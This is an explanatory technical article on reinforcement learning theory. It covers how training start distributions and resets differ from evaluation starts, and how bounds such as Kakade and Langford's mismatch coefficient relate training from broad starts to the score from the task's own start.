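# Exploration starts and evaluation starts in reinforcement learning: what a trained agent's score measures

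## Start states, resets and the two uses of an environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game, a simulated robot or a web browser. The agent receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. It usually practises in separate attempts. Researchers often let it practise from many starting situations and then score it from the one situation that defines the task. A situation that begins a practice attempt is called an exploration start, and one that begins a scored attempt is called an evaluation start.

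### States, actions, rewards and values

Most of the theory describes an environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, define an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a start distribution D. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, and an action is a choice available to the agent in that state. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each possible next state, and they depend only on the current state and action. The reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action. The start distribution gives the chance that an attempt begins in each state.

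States and actions differ widely between problems. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) gives examples of states ranging from robot joint angles to the text of a dialogue so far, and of actions ranging from motor torques to calls to other software. Its taxonomy places the transition rules in the environment, but the reward, start distribution and time limit in the task, so one environment can be used for many tasks.

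A small example is a corridor of ten squares, numbered 0 to 9. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are left and right. The agent starts on square 0, so D assigns probability 1 to that square. Square 9 is the goal and is absorbing, which means an agent that reaches it stays there. The agent receives a reward of 1 for every time step it spends on square 9 and no reward on any other square.

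A policy is the rule, fixed or learned, by which an agent chooses an action in each state, such as "always move right". An episode is one run of a policy from a start state to the end of the attempt, which is usually represented mathematically as an absorbing state. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.9^9, or about 0.39, of the same reward received immediately.

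The value of a state s under a policy π, written V_π(s), is the expected return when π begins in s. Papers scale it differently. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10 when γ = 0.9. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, leave the sum as it is, while Kakade and Langford multiply it by 1 − γ to keep values on the same scale as rewards. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, argues for multiplying by 1 − γ because an error of a given size is then the same fraction of the maximum for every γ. On that scale, "always move right" has a value of 0.39 from square 0, 0.66 from square 5 and 1 from the goal.

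It makes no mathematical difference whether a task has one start state or a distribution of them. The standard trick, given in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (2023), is to add a dummy state where every episode begins and from which any action leads to a state drawn from the start distribution.

### Experience and scores

An environment has two uses in reinforcement learning. During training, it generates experience, the states and rewards that a learning algorithm uses to improve the policy. During evaluation, the policy runs in the environment for a number of episodes, and its score is the average return. The same simulator often serves both purposes.

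Kakade remarked that reinforcement learning has no sharp boundary between training and testing, because time spent improving a policy is often time not spent using it. In practice, though, users often separate the two. *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks*, the guide for the widely used software library Stable-Baselines3, recommends a separate test environment, since most algorithms add random exploratory actions during training, and averaging the reward over several test episodes, usually between 5 and 20. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a "deployment" setting, where only the final policy is scored, from a "continuing" setting, where every reward in the agent's lifetime counts, as with a robot that must keep a home clean while it learns.

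Where the two uses are separate, each can have its own start distribution. Let D be the distribution for evaluation and μ the one for training. There are then two quantities that a policy might maximise:

η_D(π) = the average of V_π(s) over start states s drawn from D

η_μ(π) = the average of V_π(s) over start states s drawn from μ

Suppose that μ gives each of the corridor's ten squares a probability of one tenth. "Always move right", which is optimal from every square, then has η_D = 0.39 and η_μ = 0.65. The second number is higher only because the average start under μ is closer to the goal. A training curve recorded from μ therefore cannot be compared with a score recorded from D, even if every other setting is equal.

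Kakade and Langford make η_D the agent's goal but optimise η_μ as a substitute, because it weights the states more evenly. Agarwal and colleagues make the same distinction between a "performance measure" and an "optimization measure". Mehra, Capone and Schneider (2025), in *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions*, point out that a designer need not train from the task's own starts, although the objective refers to them. The training distribution can also change during training. The method in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses a new one at every training iteration and still measures progress from the original. Designers usually choose different training starts in the hope that the agent will learn faster.

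Many papers nevertheless specify a single start distribution and use it for both exploration and evaluation without comment. *A State-Distribution Matching Approach to Non-Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is unusual in stating that, in the ordinary episodic setting, the policy explores from the same distribution it is later evaluated from. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), a study of simulated walking, describes the start distribution's impact on training as "often neglected".

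A start-state distribution may be someone's choice even when it looks like a fixed part of the environment. The Atari 2600 console, whose games have been a standard benchmark for over a decade, is deterministic. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) recounts that the developers of DQN, a game-playing agent, worried that an agent would overfit to this determinism, so they started each episode with a random number of idle actions, from 0 to 30. Most implementations still do this, which gives the benchmark a range of start states that the original games did not have.

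### The visitation distribution

A start distribution fixes only the first state of an episode. To describe where a policy goes afterwards, theorists use the visitation distribution, the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each state:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [Pr(s_0 = s) + γ Pr(s_1 = s) + γ² Pr(s_2 = s) + …]

Here s_t is the state at time t, and the probabilities depend on both the policy and the start distribution. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Equivalently, if the walk has probability 1 − γ of ending before each step, d(s) is the probability that it ends in state s.

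In the corridor example, an agent that starts on square 0 and always moves right is on each square k below 9 only at time k. With γ = 0.9, the sum for that square has one nonzero term, so the square's weight is 0.1 × 0.9^k. The agent reaches the goal at time 9 and stays there, so the goal's weight is 0.1 × (0.9^9 + 0.9^10 + …) = 0.9^9.

| Square | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
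| Weight | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.081 | 0.073 | 0.066 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.387 |

Each of squares 0 to 8 would appear once in a plain log of the episode, so the decline from 0.100 to 0.043 comes entirely from the discount. With γ = 0.99, the goal's weight would rise to about 0.91.

The goal's weight equals the value of square 0 because, as Kakade and Langford note, η_D(π) is the average reward over states and actions when the states follow the visitation distribution from D. The reward in the corridor is 1 on the goal and 0 elsewhere, so this average is the goal's weight. Much of the theory of start distributions likewise turns questions about rewards over time into questions about how much weight each state has.

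### What kinds of reset are possible

Training from μ requires a way to get the agent there. A reset puts the environment into a chosen state, and environments differ greatly in which resets they allow.

At the restrictive end, the environment draws a start state once and never resets. In the deployment setting of Sharma and colleagues, the agent trains this way but is still evaluated from D. A robot learning to close a door must then also learn to open it so that it can try again. Some mistakes are permanent, as when a robot arm pushes an object out of its own reach. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) trained an agent without resets to gather ingredients for a salad in a small grid world. The agent got stuck in the corners and hardly ever received a reward.

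Most algorithms assume that the environment returns to a state drawn from D whenever an episode ends. Sharma and colleagues put the typical interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, which for a robot means seconds or minutes. Resetting a simulator takes no extra work, but *Leave no Trace* (2017) explains that a reset in robotics requires either a hard-coded routine or a person to put everything back. Help every few hours or days would be easier to arrange, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that this corresponds to one reset every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

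Besides returning to D, a simulator can usually return the agent to any state it has already visited. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) call this "local access" in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*. The programmer only has to save checkpoints of the simulator. In the corridor, an agent that has once reached square 6 could begin its next episode there instead of walking from square 0.

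The most permissive arrangement lets the agent try any action in any state, including states it has never seen. Theorists call this a generative model, and Yin and colleagues call it random access. With it, the corridor agent could begin its first episode on square 8. In larger problems, it is hard to know which states are possible. Someone has to specify which positions and velocities a robot arm can physically have, or which images can occur as frames of a game. Local access avoids this problem because it only returns the agent to states that have already occurred, so they must be possible.

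Kakade and Langford assume another form of access, the restart distribution. The agent can ask for a state drawn from a fixed distribution μ but cannot choose which one. Kakade ranks this between a single chain of experience with no resets and the generative model. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari treat it as separate from local access and study a "hybrid" that offers both. These papers use the word "online" differently. In Kakade's thesis it means learning without resets, whereas Yin and colleagues and Krishnamurthy and colleagues use it for learning with resets to D.

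An agent that is allowed to reset its environment during training is not automatically allowed to do so during evaluation. In *Exploring Restart Distributions*, Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018) restart their agents from remembered states while they learn, then evaluate the policies on the original task without these restarts. By contrast, the Go program AlphaGo also used its simulator during play, to search ahead from the current position. A score obtained this way measures the combined performance of the policy and the simulator.

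### Other differences between training and evaluation

Start states are one of the things a designer can change for training. They differ from the others in that changing them leaves the rest of the MDP as it was. Tavakoli and colleagues stress that every later transition still comes from the real environment, however they pick the first state.

Using a different exploration policy also leaves the environment unchanged. Many algorithms train with a policy that occasionally takes a random action, and evaluate the version without the random actions. The random actions change which states the agent visits, but it still has to reach each one by acting from the episode's start state, whereas a reset can place it in a state that its own behaviour would almost never produce.

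Changing the reward is riskier. Designers often add intermediate rewards to guide learning, but Co-Reyes and colleagues warn that the best policy for the altered reward may not be the best for the original. Atari agents commonly train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so a reward of 1,000 counts the same as a reward of 1, as Castro observes. They also train with discounted rewards, although the published scores are undiscounted totals.

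The training and evaluation environments can also have different rules. *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) reports experiments on two small standard problems, Taxi and Cliff Walking. The environment sometimes replaced the agent's action with a random one during training, but never during evaluation. A path along the edge of a cliff is more dangerous when actions can be replaced at random, so the two environments can favour different policies even from the same start.

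In principle, if the same action in the same state still leads to the same next states with the same probabilities, and earns the same reward, then only the starts or the agent's behaviour have changed. In practice, the result of this check depends on what counts as part of the state. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), the training and test environments share their rules and rewards and differ only in their initial state, so a new level of the game is formally a new start in one large MDP. Co-Reyes and colleagues made a hunting task easier by adding docile deer that walk towards the agent. They class this as a change to the start distribution because the deer are there when the episode begins, though someone watching the game would more likely say that the rules had changed.

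## How start states decide what an agent experiences

A reinforcement learning agent learns mainly from the states it visits, which depend on where its episodes begin and on the policy it follows. Early in training the policy is poor, often close to random, so an agent that always begins in the same state visits nearby states many times and distant ones rarely or never. If the reward is far from the start, the agent has little evidence for improving its policy, and its next episodes will be much like the last ones.

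The dependence is easiest to see in policy gradient methods. These algorithms change a policy's action probabilities in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. This direction is the gradient. Suppose that the policy has a separate probability of moving right in each state, and that left is the only alternative. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) gives the part of the gradient that belongs to state s as

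d(s) × [Q(s, right) − Q(s, left)]

Here d(s) is the state's weight in the visitation distribution, or how often the agent visits s, and Q(s, right) is the expected return from moving right once in s and then following the current policy. The bracket measures how much the choice matters in that state. If d(s) is close to zero, the product is too, even when the bracket is large.

Kakade and Langford say the fundamental problem with policy gradients is that the objective η_D barely changes when the agent improves in unlikely states, even when it needs those improvements to do well. In 2025, Mehra and colleagues gave the same reason for training from a separate start distribution.

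### A chain in which random play drifts away from the goal

Kakade and Langford illustrate the problem with a chain of n states. The agent starts at the left end, and the goal is at the right end. In each state, two of the three actions move the agent left and the third moves it right. An untrained agent that chooses actions at random needs an average of 3(2^n − n − 1) steps to reach the goal.

To see where the formula comes from, number the states from 0 and let t_k be the average time to get from state k to state k + 1. In state 0, moving left leaves the agent where it is. It has a one-third chance of advancing at each step, so t_0 = 3. In any later state, the agent uses one step and has a two-thirds chance of landing one state further back. It must then recover that ground and try again:

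t_k = 1 + (2/3)(t_{k−1} + t_k), which simplifies to t_k = 3 + 2t_{k−1}

The times are 3, 9, 21, 45 and so on, each more than double the one before, and their sum is the formula above.

Adding a second "left" action to the ten-square corridor turns it into this chain. Random play then takes 3,039 steps on average to reach a goal nine squares away. With 50 squares, the average is about 3 × 10^15 steps, or roughly a century on a simulator running a million steps per second.

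Until the agent reaches the goal, all its rewards are zero, and so is any sensible estimate of the gradient. Kakade and Langford point out that zero is quite an accurate estimate of the gradient's size, because the true gradient is tiny. But it gives no direction in which to change the policy. A designer would also expect a gradient near zero from a policy that has finished learning, so its size alone does not distinguish success from failure. They also do not think the agent could use experience from another policy that reaches the goal quickly, because importance sampling, the standard correction for the difference between the two policies, would need exponentially large weights.

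Now suppose that each episode begins on a square chosen uniformly at random. In the ten-square chain, one episode in ten begins on square 8, next to the goal, and a third of those reach the goal on the first move. The agent can therefore learn what to do on the square next to the goal from about one episode in 30, or one in 150 if the chain has 50 squares. Once the agent in the ten-square chain has learned to move right on square 8, it can learn from episodes that begin on square 7, and so on back to square 0.

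The broad start helps by giving the agent many brief attempts near the goal, so the episodes must be short. An agent that begins on square 8 still takes 1,533 steps on average to reach the goal, half as many as the full journey takes, because it tends to keep drifting left once it goes the wrong way.

In this chain the exact gradient is tiny but still points towards a better policy. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* describes a variant in which it does not. Instead of rewards, the agent receives a penalty at each step, which is 1 in the leftmost state, 0 in the rightmost and 2 anywhere between. It starts in the leftmost state with a policy of always moving left. Because it never leaves, every other state has d(s) = 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient. In the leftmost state, moving right would only take the agent to a state with a higher penalty, and its policy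 would then bring it straight back. The policy is a local optimum, meaning that no small change improves it, and even unlimited data from this start would not help a gradient method escape.

Starting some episodes in every state removes the trap. An agent that begins at the right end can learn that staying there incurs no penalty, and its policy can then improve in the states to the left in turn. According to the paper, the literature does not always highlight this requirement, although many applied papers assume diverse starting states.

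### A two-state problem in which learning reduces exploration

The same difficulty can arise even when the reward is nearby. *A Natural Policy Gradient* (Kakade, 2002) gives an example with only two states, i and j, which Kakade and Langford reuse. In each state the agent can stay or cross to the other. Staying in i gives a reward of 1, staying in j gives 2, and crossing gives 0. The agent runs without resets, and its objective is the average reward per step. The best policy is to go to j and stay there, which gives an average reward of 2.

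The initial policy stays with probability 0.8 in i but only 0.1 in j, so the agent spends about 0.8 of its time in i and 0.2 in j. Under this policy, staying in i is the better choice. A visit to j takes just over two steps, including both crossings, and earns 0.22 on average because the agent usually leaves immediately. Staying in i for the same time would earn just over 2. Crossing from i becomes the better choice only once the agent's probability of staying in j exceeds two-thirds.

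At first the gradient increases the probability of staying in each state. But it weights each state by the time the agent spends there, so the policy changes faster in i. The agent then crosses to j less often, which slows learning in j further. The share of time in j falls from 0.2 to about 10^-7, and the average reward stays near 1, half the achievable level, for a long time.

Kakade computed these results from the exact gradient, which eventually leads to the best policy. An agent that had to estimate the gradient from experience would do much worse, since when visits to j were rarest, it would visit j about once in ten million steps.

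A broad start distribution puts a floor under the number of visits. Suppose that each episode has probability 1 − γ of ending at every step and that the next one begins in a state drawn from μ. Then every policy satisfies

d(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s)

The right-hand side is the contribution of the episode's first state, and later visits can only add to it. With γ = 0.99 and equal chances of starting in i and j, the agent spends at least 0.005 of its time in j, or one step in 200. It therefore keeps getting evidence about j, however strongly it learns to stay in i. Restarting every episode in i would not guarantee any time in j. Kakade and Langford use the same inequality to bound how far a policy trained from μ can fall short when scored from D.

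Kakade's paper proposes another remedy, the natural gradient, which doesn't require changing the starts. This update takes account of how parameter changes affect the policy's action probabilities. In a problem like this one, it cancels the weighting by visits, so the policy changes at a similar rate in both states. It reduced the time to reach the best policy by a factor of 10^7, without any resets. But it cannot replace missing experience. In the chain, an agent that has never reached the goal has only zero rewards to learn from, whatever weights its update gives them.

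### Restarts in a four-room grid

The two examples are constructed to make the problem severe. Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, measured the effects of different starts in a less extreme environment, a small grid divided into four rooms. It has one goal 10 steps from the start with a reward of 5, and another 17 steps away with a reward of 10. With probability one-third, the agent moves as if it had chosen one of the other three directions.

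All their agents used Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. One version began every episode at the task's start, and another began in a state drawn uniformly from the whole grid. A third received a bonus reward for actions it had rarely tried. A fourth restarted in states it had already visited, with probability inversely proportional to the number of visits. The last version combined these restarts with the bonus.

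Jordan and colleagues ran each version 100 times and tracked two quantities. One was the return from the start state, which is what a benchmark would normally report. The other compared the policy's values with the optimal ones in every state:

distance = √( Σ_s [v_π(s) − v*(s)]² )

Here v_π(s) is the value of the learned policy π in state s, and v*(s) is the best value available to a policy that takes occasional random actions, as these agents did. A policy can have a good return from the start but a large distance, because it may act badly in states it seldom reaches.

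The exploration methods, especially restarts, improved the policy over a larger part of the grid. Restarts in rarely visited states behaved much like uniform starts. This is encouraging for practice because restarts in visited states need only local access to the simulator.

No version came close to the optimal values everywhere. Jordan and colleagues suspected that this was partly because they never reduced the step size, which controls how far each new experience moves an estimate, but they did not test this. A broad start gave the agent evidence from more states but did not ensure that it learned the right values. The distance also counts every state equally, including states that a good policy would rarely enter from the task's start, so reducing it may not produce an equal improvement in the score from D.

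Two further experiments tracked what the agents did during training. When the exploration bonus was too small, the agent tended to keep returning to the nearby goal instead of exploring, much as the two-state agent settled in state i. With the largest bonus, it practically ignored the goals until the bonus had faded. Using restarts along with the bonus increased the time spent in the room farthest from the start, at both bonus sizes and at every level of random movement tested.

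### More frequent resets to the same start

A designer can also change an agent's experience by sending it back to the same start more often. Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026), in *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, studied agents that returned to the start with a fixed probability at every training step. A reset did not erase anything the agent had learned, and the agent did not learn from the move back to the start. They evaluated the learned policy without resets or exploratory actions.

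The main experiment used an open grid of 120 by 120 squares, with a single reward 40 steps from the start. During training the agent moved entirely at random while it learned values in the background. It learned a near-optimal route sooner with moderate reset rates than without resets, partly because resets cut short random walks that wander far from the goal. But resets also interrupt some walks that were about to succeed, so above the best rate the agent reaches the goal less often.

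Faster search did not explain the whole gain. Zhou and colleagues applied the same resets to a random walker that did not learn and measured how much sooner it reached the goal. At every nonzero reset rate, the resets sped up learning more than they sped up search. The learning agent also moved at random throughout, so the difference could not have come from it exploring better as its policy improved.

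They attribute it to how value estimates spread. The agent used Q-learning, which updates an action's estimated value using its reward and the estimated value of the next state. All estimates start at zero, so when the agent first reaches the goal, only the last action gains a positive estimate. On a later visit, the action before that can gain one, and so on back towards the start. Resets remove many of the roundabout routes, and positive estimates spread back towards the start in fewer successful episodes along the shorter routes that remain. This effect kept growing with the reset rate, even at rates so high that the agent rarely reached the goal.

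Resetting at fixed intervals, which closely resembles an ordinary time limit on episodes, produced a larger maximum speedup than random resetting, but over a narrower range of rates. A fixed limit cuts off every long excursion, including successful ones if the limit is too short. On this grid, a limit below 40 steps would make the goal unreachable, while random resets at the same average rate would still allow some longer attempts.

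On another grid, with a cliff between the start and the goal, high reset rates slowed the random walker but still accelerated learning. The resets did not change the optimal policy because they altered neither the rewards nor the definition of value. Lowering the discount factor γ, by contrast, made a longer route away from the cliff optimal and did not speed up learning.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a neural network on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They deepened the valley and gave a reward only at the top. Intermediate reset rates helped, mainly because the car found the goal more often. Very high rates interrupted the car before it could build momentum.

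The benefit disappeared when the goal was easier to find or the rewards were more informative. In the standard, shallower valley, the car reached the goal reliably without resets, and adding them did not help. In the deeper valley, a penalty of 1 per step gave the network something to learn from each time the car moved. The learning curves for different reset rates largely overlapped, and the highest rates did slight harm. Resets also slowed learning on a smaller open grid, where a random walk cannot stray as far. Zhou and colleagues expect that agents will still need richer exploration methods when rewards are misleading or the full state cannot be observed.

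More frequent resets would also not help random play reach the goal in Kakade and Langford's chain. Square 0 is the farthest square from the goal, so a reset to it either changes nothing or undoes progress.

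## Why training from broad starts can improve performance from one start

A broad start distribution gives an agent evidence about more states, but the agent's score still comes from D. Practice in the middle of a maze raises the score only if it improves what the agent does after starting at the entrance. Kakade and Langford proved that it does under certain conditions. Their argument has four premises:

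1. One policy is optimal from every start state at once.
2. The learner can represent that policy.
3. The exploratory distribution μ covers the states that the optimal policy visits when it starts from D.
4. Training from μ leaves little room for improvement, on average, in the states that the agent visits.

If all four hold, the trained policy also performs well from D.

### One optimal policy for all starts

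Transitions in an MDP depend only on the current state and action, so the best action on square 5 of the corridor is the same whether the episode began there or the agent walked there from square 0. A single policy can therefore be optimal from every state, a result that Agarwal and colleagues credit to Bellman and Dreyfus (1959). In the corridor, "always move right" maximises both η_D and η_μ, so training from μ does not change the optimal policy.

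The learner must be able to represent a policy that chooses the best action in every state. If a small network cannot, it may have to do worse in some states to do better in others, and the best compromise for μ can be a poor one for D. Some algorithms have a further requirement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that Kakade and Langford's algorithm can fail even when the class of policies contains the optimal one, unless the class also contains the improved policies that the algorithm searches for during training.

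Even when some policy is optimal from both μ and D, training from μ can produce a policy that fails from D if μ leaves out part of the route. Suppose μ covers only squares 5 to 9. A policy that moves right on those squares and left on the others is optimal from μ, but it scores zero from square 0. Training is also never perfect, so a designer needs to know how much a small error under μ can lower the score from D. Kakade and Langford answer this with a formula now known as the performance difference lemma.

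### The performance difference lemma

The lemma compares two policies through advantages. The advantage of action a in state s is

A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s)

This is the gain from taking action a once in state s and following π afterwards, compared with following π throughout. Values here are multiplied by 1 − γ, as in Kakade and Langford's paper, so they lie between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

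Let a second policy, π′, run from a state s_0, and let r_t be its reward at time t. On average, the advantage of the action it takes at time t is

(1 − γ)r_t + γV_π(s_{t+1}) − V_π(s_t)

Now multiply each step's advantage by γ^t and add them up. The rewards add up to V_π′(s_0), the value of the second policy. Most of the other terms cancel. Step 0 contributes +γV_π(s_1), for example, and step 1 contributes −γV_π(s_1). Only −V_π(s_0) is left, so

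V_π′(s_0) − V_π(s_0) = the average of [A_π(s_0, a_0) + γA_π(s_1, a_1) + γ²A_π(s_2, a_2) + …]

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on are the weights in the visitation distribution, apart from its factor of 1 − γ. Averaging over starts from D therefore gives the lemma:

η_D(π′) − η_D(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d′(s) × [the average of A_π(s, a) over the actions that π′ takes in s]

Here d′ is the visitation distribution of π′ from D.

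For example, let π be "always move left" in the corridor, with γ = 0.9. Its value is zero on squares 0 to 8. Square 8 is the only square where changing a single action would help, because moving right there reaches the goal. That move has an advantage of 0.9. The optimal policy, "always move right", has a visitation weight of 0.043 on square 8 when it starts from square 0. The lemma therefore gives a difference in value of 0.043 × 0.9/0.1 = 0.387, which equals the value of "always move right" from square 0.

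The lemma weights advantages by how often the better policy visits each state, but an agent collects data with its current policy. An agent that always moves left from square 0 therefore never collects data on square 8, which has the only advantage that counts here.

### From the lemma to a bound

Let d_μ be the visitation distribution of the trained policy π when its episodes start from μ. Suppose that training has reduced the average advantage still available in those states to less than ε:

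Σ_s d_μ(s) × max_a A_π(s, a) < ε

Let d_opt be the visitation distribution of an optimal policy from D. By the lemma, the trained policy's shortfall from D, η_D(optimal) − η_D(π), is at most

1/(1 − γ) × Σ_s d_opt(s) × max_a A_π(s, a)

The two sums contain the same advantages with different weights. None of these maximum advantages is negative, since the best action is at least as good as what π does. Replacing the weights d_μ(s) with d_opt(s) can therefore increase the sum by no more than the largest ratio between them:

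shortfall ≤ ε/(1 − γ) × max_s [d_opt(s)/d_μ(s)]

A designer does not know d_μ in advance, because it depends on the policy that training will produce. But each episode's first state guarantees that d_μ(s) ≥ (1 − γ)μ(s). Substituting this gives Kakade and Langford's bound:

shortfall ≤ ε/(1 − γ)² × max_s [d_opt(s)/μ(s)]

The last factor is the mismatch coefficient. It is the largest ratio, across all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state when starting from D to that state's probability under μ.

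Of the other factors, ε measures how much improvement the learner has missed in its own training states. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) appears because a small loss at each step adds up over an episode, whose effective length is about 1/(1 − γ) steps. The second factor of 1/(1 − γ) covers the case where a policy leaves its start state immediately and never returns. "Always move left" does this on square 8, and with uniform starts it spends exactly (1 − γ)μ(8) = 0.01 of its time there.

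The coefficient is 1, its lowest possible value, if μ equals d_opt. It is infinite if μ gives zero probability to any state that the optimal policy visits. Xiao (2022) notes in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that it is at most the number of states if μ is uniform. μ does not need to cover states that the optimal policy avoids, and covering them can raise the coefficient. If the corridor had a side passage of 90 squares and μ were uniform over all 100, the coefficient would be ten times as large, because each useful square would get a tenth as many starts.

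### The bound in the corridor

With uniform starts in the ordinary corridor, μ(s) is 0.1 for every square. The largest value of d_opt is 0.387, at the goal, so the mismatch coefficient is about 3.9. Since (1 − γ)² = 0.01, the shortfall from square 0 is at most about 387ε.

This bound is very loose. The worst possible shortfall from square 0 is 0.387, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001. For "always move left", the average available advantage is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009, and the bound allows a shortfall of about 3.5, nine times the true shortfall. The bound is loose because it applies the goal's ratio of 3.9 to every square, although the only available improvement is on square 8, where the ratio is 0.43.

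If every training episode starts on square 0, μ is zero on the other nine squares and this form of the bound is infinite. The argument then gives no guarantee, but training can still succeed. In this corridor, an agent that moves at random from square 0 reaches the goal after 90 steps on average, which is soon enough to learn from.

The earlier form of the bound, with d_μ in the denominator, can be finite even from a single start. *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026) points out that a policy that tries every action has some chance of visiting every reachable state. But the ratio can still be very large. In the version of the corridor with two "left" actions, it is about 550 for a random policy starting from square 0, and each additional square multiplies it by about 2.3.

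Bounds like these are poor predictions, but they show what the result depends on. Kakade and Langford's bound does not contain the number of states, for example, so a large environment is not necessarily hard if μ is well chosen. They conclude that a designer should use any prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) describes such knowledge as natural for a domain expert to provide. An engineer may know roughly which positions a robot arm must pass through without knowing which motor commands will get it there.

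Bounds are less reliable for ranking algorithms. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) warn in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* that an algorithm with a better upper bound may not be the better one unless both bounds are known to be tight.

### Conservative policy iteration

The bound assumes that training can make ε small. Kakade and Langford's algorithm for doing so, conservative policy iteration, changes the policy a little at a time. It relies on a subroutine, the "greedy policy chooser", that looks for a better policy using data from the current one. Suppose that the chooser's policy always comes within c of the largest average advantage available. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each round has four steps:

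1. Start episodes from μ, follow the current policy π, and give the chooser the resulting data. It returns a candidate policy π′.
2. Run more episodes from μ to estimate the average advantage of π′ to within c/3.
3. If the estimate is below 2c/3, stop and return π.
4. Otherwise, replace π with a mixture that follows π′ with a small probability α and π the rest of the time, and begin again.

The mixture makes the algorithm conservative. The candidate looks good in the states that π visits, but following it completely could lead the agent to different states, where the candidate's choices may be bad. With a small α, the new policy visits nearly the same states as the old one, so the estimated advantage remains a good guide. The algorithm sets α in proportion to the estimated advantage minus c/3, so it takes larger steps when the estimated advantage is larger.

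Each update raises η_μ by at least c²/72. Since η_μ cannot exceed 1, the algorithm stops after at most 72/c² updates. When it stops, the average available advantage is below 2c, so the bound applies with ε = 2c. These results hold with high probability rather than with certainty, because the estimates come from random episodes.

These guarantees are also conservative. The corridor bound would be informative only if c were below 0.0005, and the limit would then be 288 million updates. Scherrer (2014), in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes*, considers the prescribed step sizes too small for practical use and recommends either searching for a good α at each update or fixing α at a small value.

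The chooser can be an ordinary regression method that predicts advantages from data. Its average error over the training states has to be small, but it can be badly wrong in a few of them. This requirement suits supervised learning, which normally controls average error. The usual guarantee for a greedy method, which switches to the new policy completely, depends instead on the largest error in any state.

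Scherrer compared conservative policy iteration with approximate policy iteration, a greedy method of this kind. The greedy method needs far fewer iterations, a number proportional to log(1/c) instead of 1/c². But its known guarantees require μ to cover the states that any sequence of policies might reach, and in some problems no μ does this. Kakade and Langford's coefficient involves only the optimal policy's visits, and some μ always makes it finite. Scherrer also analysed an adaptation of policy search by dynamic programming, which nearly matches the conservative guarantee in about as few iterations as the greedy method. Like conservative policy iteration, it must store every policy it produces, which can take a lot of memory.

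Each conservative update improves η_μ but may temporarily lower η_D, the score the designer cares about. Kakade and Langford suggest including some starts from D in the training distribution. If a fifth of the starts come from D and the rest from μ, the mismatch coefficient rises by at most a quarter, and the agent trains directly on the task it will be scored on.

### How the coefficient affects policy gradient methods

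Policy gradient methods, which adjust a single set of parameters, are more common in practice than conservative policy iteration. Agarwal and colleagues extended the argument to these methods. They assumed that the algorithm knows the exact gradient, so their results cover how many updates it needs but not how many episodes it would take to estimate each gradient.

Their first step replaces ε in Kakade and Langford's bound with a measure of the gradient. If no small change to the policy can improve η_μ much, and the mismatch coefficient is moderate, then the policy is nearly optimal from D. A gradient method therefore cannot get stuck at a bad policy whose gradient is zero, which can happen when it trains from a single start.

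The coefficient also affects how many updates training needs. If it doubles, the gradient must become half as large to guarantee the same score from D. Under the standard analysis, reaching that smaller gradient takes about four times as many updates, so the number of updates grows with the square of the coefficient.

The table gives the number of updates that guarantee a policy whose value from D is within Δ of optimal. C is the mismatch coefficient, n is the number of states and m is the number of actions. Agarwal and colleagues do not multiply values by 1 − γ, so the optimal value from square 0 is 3.87 on their scale, and the last column uses Δ = 1.

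| Method | Updates that are enough | Corridor with Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient ascent | 64γnmC²/((1 − γ)⁶Δ²) | 17 billion |
| Softmax policy gradient with a log barrier | 320n²m²C²/((1 − γ)⁶Δ²) | 1.9 trillion |
| Natural policy gradient | 2/((1 − γ)²Δ) | 200 |

Projected gradient ascent changes the action probabilities directly and then moves them to the nearest valid set of probabilities. A softmax policy has a parameter for each action in each state, and each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its parameter. The log barrier is a penalty that keeps every probability away from zero. For the first two methods, the corridor figures assume uniform starts. The figures are worst-case guarantees, and training would normally take far fewer updates. Xiao later improved the result for projected gradient ascent, replacing (1 − γ)⁶Δ² with (1 − γ)⁵Δ, but the coefficient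 is still squared.

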